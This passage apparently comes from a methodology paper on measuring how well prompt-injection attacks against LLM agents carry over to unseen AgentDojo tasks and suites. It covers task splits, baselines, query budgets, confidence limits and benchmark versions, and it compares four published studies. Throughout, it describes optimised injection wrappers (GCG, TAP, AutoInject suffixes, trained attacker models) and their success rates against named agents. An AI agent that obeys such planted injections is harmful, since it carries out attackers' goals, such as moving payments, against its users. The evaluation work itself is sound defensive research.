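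Even if injections succeed more often when their goals are close to the user's task, they may not transfer better. An injection that tells the agent to move a recurring payment by one day leaves it with no payment to change if the next user wants a hotel. The context-fitting injections that worked on GPT-5 may have the same weakness. Gong and colleagues generated new goals and injections for each task, so they didn't test whether an injection written for one task worked on others.

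Fitting an attack to the user's task may make it more likely to succeed. Ma and colleagues' attacker normally learns only how many user tasks an injection succeeded on. When they gave it a separate result for each task, its success rate in Travel rose from 8.6% to 15.7% against a defended GPT-4o-mini agent.

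## How to test generalisation fairly

An attack's results in a new domain depend on how well the attack carries over, how difficult the domain is, and luck. Researchers can separate these factors if they plan the comparison before they develop any attacks. For example, they might test whether a wrapper developed in AgentDojo's Workspace, Slack and Banking suites also works in Travel.

### Split the tasks before pairing them

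In each suite, the researchers should divide the user tasks into a development half and a test half, do the same with the injection tasks, and only then form pairs. Travel has 20 user tasks and seven injection tasks, which gives four groups of pairs:

| | 3 development injection tasks | 4 test injection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **10 development user tasks** | 30 pairs, for developing attacks | 40 pairs, new attacker goal |
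| **10 test user tasks** | 30 pairs, new user task | 40 pairs, both new |

An attack developed in Travel may use only the 30 development pairs. The researchers should report results for the four groups separately, because an average over all 140 pairs can hide a large drop. Hofer and colleagues found such a drop for GCG wrappers on unfamiliar tasks.

Splitting the finished pairs at random doesn't test generalisation to new tasks, because each task belongs to many pairs. Suppose researchers hold out a random fifth of the Travel pairs. The user task in a test pair is new only if that task's six other pairs are also held out, which happens about once in 30,000 cases. Almost every test pair would therefore combine two familiar tasks.

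The AutoInject experiments contain a milder form of this error. Chen and colleagues developed suffixes on five Banking pairs, then tested them with one attacker goal on all 16 Banking user tasks. Two of the five source pairs already used that goal, so they were also test pairs. The overlap affects only 2.5% of the runs, so it hardly matters for the 45% success rate on GPT-4o-mini. But the 1.7% rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash represents 4 successes in 240 runs, and all 4 could have come from the 6 runs that tested a suffix on its own source pair.

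A random split can put most of the easily attacked tasks in one half. Researchers can repeat the experiment with several splits and keep the share of action-open user tasks, which are usually easier to attack, the same in both halves. They should also look for supposedly new tasks that are essentially the same as tasks in the other half, such as sending an email to a stranger in two suites, and report results with and without them.

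### Run several attacks on the same test tasks

The researchers should run at least three attacks on the 40 Travel pairs with two new tasks:

- the attacker's goal as a plain instruction, which gives an idea of how hard the tasks are;
- the wrapper developed in the other three suites;
- a wrapper developed in Travel, on the development pairs.

The difference between the two wrappers is the transfer gap. The plain instruction makes it possible to calculate how much of the benefit of local development the imported wrapper achieves:

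$$\text{share of benefit}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(S\to T)-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{plain})}{\mathrm{ASR}(T\to T)-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{plain})}.$$

On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction almost never worked in Travel, while the imported GCG wrappers succeeded 12.5% of the time and attacks tuned to Travel 15.0%. The imported wrappers therefore achieved about 83% of the gain from tuning to Travel, although their success rate was half what it was where they were developed. This ratio is unstable when tuning to the target domain adds little over the plain instruction, so the three success rates should be reported with it. The ratio is undefined for GPT-5, because the attacks tuned to Travel failed too.

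The Travel wrapper should be developed in the same way as the imported one. Hofer and colleagues optimised each universal wrapper on 18 source pairs, so the local wrapper should also be optimised on 18 pairs, all from the development half. Their local attacks instead targeted one Travel pair each. At an average of 0.6 hours per search, one round of TAP searches over the 20 Travel pairs takes about 12 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for one universal wrapper. The local attacks were therefore developed with more search time and directly on the test tasks, but each search used only one case.

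A more complete experiment would leave out each suite in turn. That requires four imported wrappers and four local ones, with perhaps five searches for each because results vary between searches. At the speeds Hofer and colleagues report, the 40 searches would take about 96 hours with TAP, which is manageable, but about 876 hours with universal GCG.

Stock attacks can't replace the local wrapper. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in the original AgentDojo paper that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. Hofer and colleagues report that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 published defences with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Low success rates for a fixed set of attacks are therefore poor evidence of security.

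### Choose the attack and the budget in advance

Choosing the best of several attacks by their test results inflates its measured success rate. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and each runs once on 20 independent tasks, the best of the ten will score about 67% on average. Researchers should choose the attack on a separate set of development tasks and run only that one on the test tasks.

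Choosing by results on the source tasks inflates the source rate, though it doesn't leak information about the test. Chen and colleagues picked the five source pairs on which attacks had succeeded most often. Anyone calculating a raw drop from such pairs should rerun the chosen attacks on them and use the new rate.

The attacks also need comparable budgets, but a single fixed budget may favour one method. Chen and colleagues rebuilt Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, which repeatedly rewrites its most promising attacks, and gave it the same 260 queries and small generator as AutoInject. On the Banking suite with GPT-5-nano, the search succeeded 13.9% of the time and AutoInject 36.6%. But the original search had used up to 800 queries and a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it might overtake AutoInject with more resources. Reporting success after, say, 50, 260 and 800 queries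 would show whether the ranking changes.

The number of attempts during the test should match too. A paper that reports ASR@10 should explain what changes between the ten attempts, because running one text ten times is a different attack from writing ten texts. Yin and colleagues wrote ten texts. Reporting ASR@1 as well makes comparison with other papers easier.

### Measure utility in the same runs

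A transferred attack can disrupt the user's task, so researchers should record for each run whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task, both, or neither.

When Chen and colleagues calculate utility under attack, they count the user's task as completed for a pair if at least one attack achieves both the user's goal and the attacker's, however many other attacks disrupted the task. If some attack succeeds but none achieves both goals, they count the user's task as failed. By this measure, the utility of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 98.5% under attack and 75.0% without an attack. They attribute the increase to training AutoInject to preserve utility. But the agent also had many chances to finish each task under attack, so the suffixes may not have made it more capable. The 98.5% figure can't be compared with the share of individual runs in which an agent finishes the user's task.

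Runs in which the agent stops to ask a question need their own category. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo isn't built to handle. Such a run counts as a failure for both the attacker and the user, but in real use the attack might still succeed if the user answered "yes".

### What zero successes in Travel can establish

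The four universal TAP wrappers that Hofer and colleagues tested against GPT-5 failed in all 480 Travel runs, 24 on each of 20 pairs. If $n$ independent trials produce no success, the 95% upper limit $p$ on the true success rate is the value at which such a result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n=480$, the limit is 0.6%, assuming that every run is independent, even the 24 runs that share a user task and attacker goal. At the other extreme, if all 24 runs had the same outcome, each pair of user task and attacker goal would supply only one observation.

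| Unit treated as independent | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 480 | 0.6% |
| Task pair | 20 | 14% |
| User task | 5 | 45% |
| Injection task | 4 | 53% |
| Optimised wrapper | 4 | 53% |

Complete independence between runs is implausible. The same wrappers succeeded in 13.5% of runs in Slack and 5.5% in Banking. If all runs in each suite were independent, at least one run would have succeeded on about 86% of the pairs, but this happened on only 60%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain pairs, and the same could be true in Travel with a larger set of tasks.

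Even the 14% limit is too optimistic, because the 20 pairs combine only five user tasks with four injection tasks and so aren't independent. If GPT-5 resists one injection task regardless of the user task, the attack fails on five pairs for a single reason. Hofer and colleagues also picked the tasks by hand for diversity rather than sampling travel tasks at random, and none of the limits fully accounts for this.

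Testing the four wrappers on more tasks would give a better estimate of how they perform, but not of what another search would find. None of the four searches produced a wrapper that works in Travel, but it is still possible that about half of all such searches would.

### Count tasks, not runs

When some attacks succeed, researchers can estimate how much the outcomes within a group resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on case $i$ in group $c$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of cases, then

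$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, which treats all cases as independent. The sum adds to it when cases in the same group tend to be above or below the average together, and is close to zero when they are unrelated. On three ordinary language-model tests, Miller found that the clustered error was 1.1 to 3.05 times the ordinary one. Miller measured the threefold increase on groups of questions about the same text, although *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item.

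The formula doesn't give a useful error estimate for the Travel result. Every score is zero, so each one equals the average and the estimated error is also zero. Researchers instead have to choose a plausible unit and calculate an upper limit, as in the table.

AgentDojo is more complicated than Miller's examples because each pair belongs to two groups, one for its user task and one for its injection task. A standard extension combines the two clustered errors and subtracts the ordinary one, which both include:

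$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{two-way}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\text{user}}^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{injection}}^2-\mathrm{SE}^2.$$

Chen and colleagues report a 58.0% success rate for AutoInject on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a 95% interval of 55% to 61%. That interval treats all 949 pairs of user and injection tasks as independent. If all pairs with the same user task had the same outcome, the interval would be about 47% to 69%. If all pairs with the same injection task had the same outcome, it would be about 40% to 76%. The real correlations are surely weaker, but the published interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

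Repeated runs of the same pair should first go into one average for that pair. Miller warns against pooling them as if they were separate questions. They do reduce random variation, but only up to a point. If each of $n$ independent pairs has its own success probability $x$, and researchers run it $K$ times, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

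More runs per pair shrink only the second term. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in an example from Miller, 480 runs would give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points when split into 24 runs on each of 20 pairs, but 3.2 points when split into four runs on each of 120 pairs. Both errors would be larger if pairs share tasks, but testing a finished wrapper on more pairs is still a better use of the runs than repeating the same pairs. Travel has 140 pairs, enough for the larger design.

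Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same applies to two attacks. Researchers should estimate the transfer gap by subtracting the imported wrapper's score from the local wrapper's score on each test pair and averaging the differences. Task difficulty affects both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated gap is half what it would be with two separate sets of test pairs. Researchers should still use clustered standard errors for the differences.

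### How suite weights change the result

The 10.4% success rate on AgentDojo that Yin and colleagues report for their GitHub-trained attacker, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent model, depends heavily on how much Slack counts. It fits the 949-pair version of the benchmark, not the 629 pairs the paper names. With the suites in the order Workspace, Banking, Travel and Slack, the calculation is

$$\frac{560\times3.4+144\times5.5+140\times8.1+105\times57.1}{949}\approx10.4\%.$$

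The paper's ASR@10 figures provide a separate check on the number of pairs in each suite. The attacker broke 17.7% of Workspace pairs within ten attempts. That matches 99 of 560 pairs, while no whole number of the original 240 pairs rounds to 17.7%. The figures for the other suites match their usual sizes of 144, 140 and 105 pairs.

The same suite results can give quite different averages. The table also includes the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained up to GPT-5.6-Luna and tested on that model.

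| How the suites count | Terra attacker on Terra | Luna attacker on Luna |
|---|---|---|
| By pairs, 949-pair version | 10.4% | 41.7% |
| By pairs, 629-pair version | 13.9% | 46.3% |
| Equally | 18.5% | 50.9% |
| By pairs, 949-pair version without Slack | 4.5% | 36.6% |

With equal weights for each suite, the success rate on Luna is less than three times the rate on Terra, but without Slack it is about eight times the rate on Terra. Equal weights make more sense for a claim about new domains, since Workspace shouldn't count for more just because it has more injection tasks. Even then, one unusual suite can dominate an average of four. Researchers should choose the weights in advance and publish the rate for each suite.

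### Keep the benchmark version fixed

Corrections to a benchmark can change success rates even if the attack and the agent stay the same. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* lists many such corrections. For example, the developers fixed a check that could mark a Workspace injection task as failed even though the agent had carried it out. They also fixed a calendar tool that sometimes calculated the wrong end time when rescheduling an event. Changes to the Travel suite led to a new version of the benchmark, and a later release fixed problems in version 1.2.

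If one team measures an imported wrapper before a benchmark correction and another team measures a local wrapper afterwards, the apparent transfer gap will include the effect of the correction. The paper should name both the software release and the benchmark version, because AgentDojo numbers them separately. It should also state whether the team used the original benchmark or a modified copy, such as the one from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. If the version changes during a study, the researchers need to rerun every attack.

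### Check whether the models already know the attacks

AgentDojo's tasks and stock attacks have been public since 2024, so a stock attack may fail on a newer agent model only because the model was trained on that text.

Stock attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on 32 hard pairs they had selected. Five of the six stock attacks failed on every pair and the sixth succeeded on one, while AutoInject succeeded on seven. The model's defensive training could have made it resistant to familiar kinds of injection in general, so these results don't show that it had trained on AgentDojo.

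Researchers can check for exposure by rewording the stock attacks without changing their strategy, then running both versions on newer models and on models released before AgentDojo. Results on the older models show whether the new wording is itself more or less effective. If rewording raises the attack success rate much more on the newer models, they have probably learned to recognise the public text. Researchers can do this for the tasks too, by writing new ones of similar difficulty and keeping them private until after the test.

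The attacker model's training data may also include the test tasks. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write wrappers. Their search didn't use AgentDojo's Travel tasks, but GPT-5's training data may have included them. A private task suite would rule this out.

### Why familiar domains still matter

A strict split can test for a kind of attacker who is rare in practice. People who plant injections know what they want the agent to do, so they don't need a text that works for unseen goals. Holding out injection tasks matters mainly when someone else reuses a wrapper for a different purpose. Similarly, an attacker who wants a bank transfer needs a text that works for many users of a banking agent, but doesn't need it to work in a travel agency too.

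Attackers may know the domain well. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt format, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if opponents know how it works. Someone who wants to attack a commercial email assistant could open an account and practise on it. For the company that sells the assistant, a test on new user tasks in the same domain is then more realistic than a test in an unseen domain, and an attack tuned to a single case gives a better idea of the worst that could happen.

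Strict splits also leave fewer test cases. Holding out half of both kinds of task reduces Travel from 140 pairs to 40. If we count each pair as one observation, an attack that failed on all 40 would have a 95% upper limit of 7.2% on its success rate, compared with 2.1% if it failed on all 140.

These objections justify reporting the familiar groups too, but not averaging them with the unfamiliar ones. A banking company may care most about new user tasks with a familiar goal, while someone studying a text on a public web page needs to know what happens when agents from other domains read it. If the paper reports each group's results separately, both can find the number they need.

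### The checks applied to four studies

The table covers four studies that tested attacks in unseen suites and reported the results in some detail. It leaves out *Neural Exec* and *AgentVigil*, which had no unseen suite, and *PISmith*, which gave no results by suite. None of the four compared an imported attack with a reusable one developed in the same unseen suite, so none cleanly estimates the transfer gap.

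| Check | CAISI | Hofer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, transfer tests | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks held out in source suites | User tasks yes, injection tasks not stated | Yes, for some of the test pairs | Partly, two source pairs also in one test | No |
| Unseen suites | Three | One | Three | Two in AgentDyn, four in AgentDojo |
| Familiar and new tasks reported separately | Only the held-out rate | Yes | No | By suite only |
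| Simple baseline on the test tasks | Stock attacks | Plain instruction | None | Stock attack and untrained attacker |
| Attack developed in the unseen suite | No | Only for single pairs | Not reported for the same pairs | No |
| Attack chosen before the test | Not stated | Yes, all four wrappers tested | Yes, by source results | Not stated |
| Comparable budgets | Not stated | Equal number of searches, unequal time | No, 260 against 3,900 queries | Ten texts per case, unequal training |
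| Utility with the transferred attack | Not reported | Not in the main results | Yes | Partly |
| Uncertainty across tasks | Not reported | Some intervals, unit not stated | Across runs only | Not in the main results |
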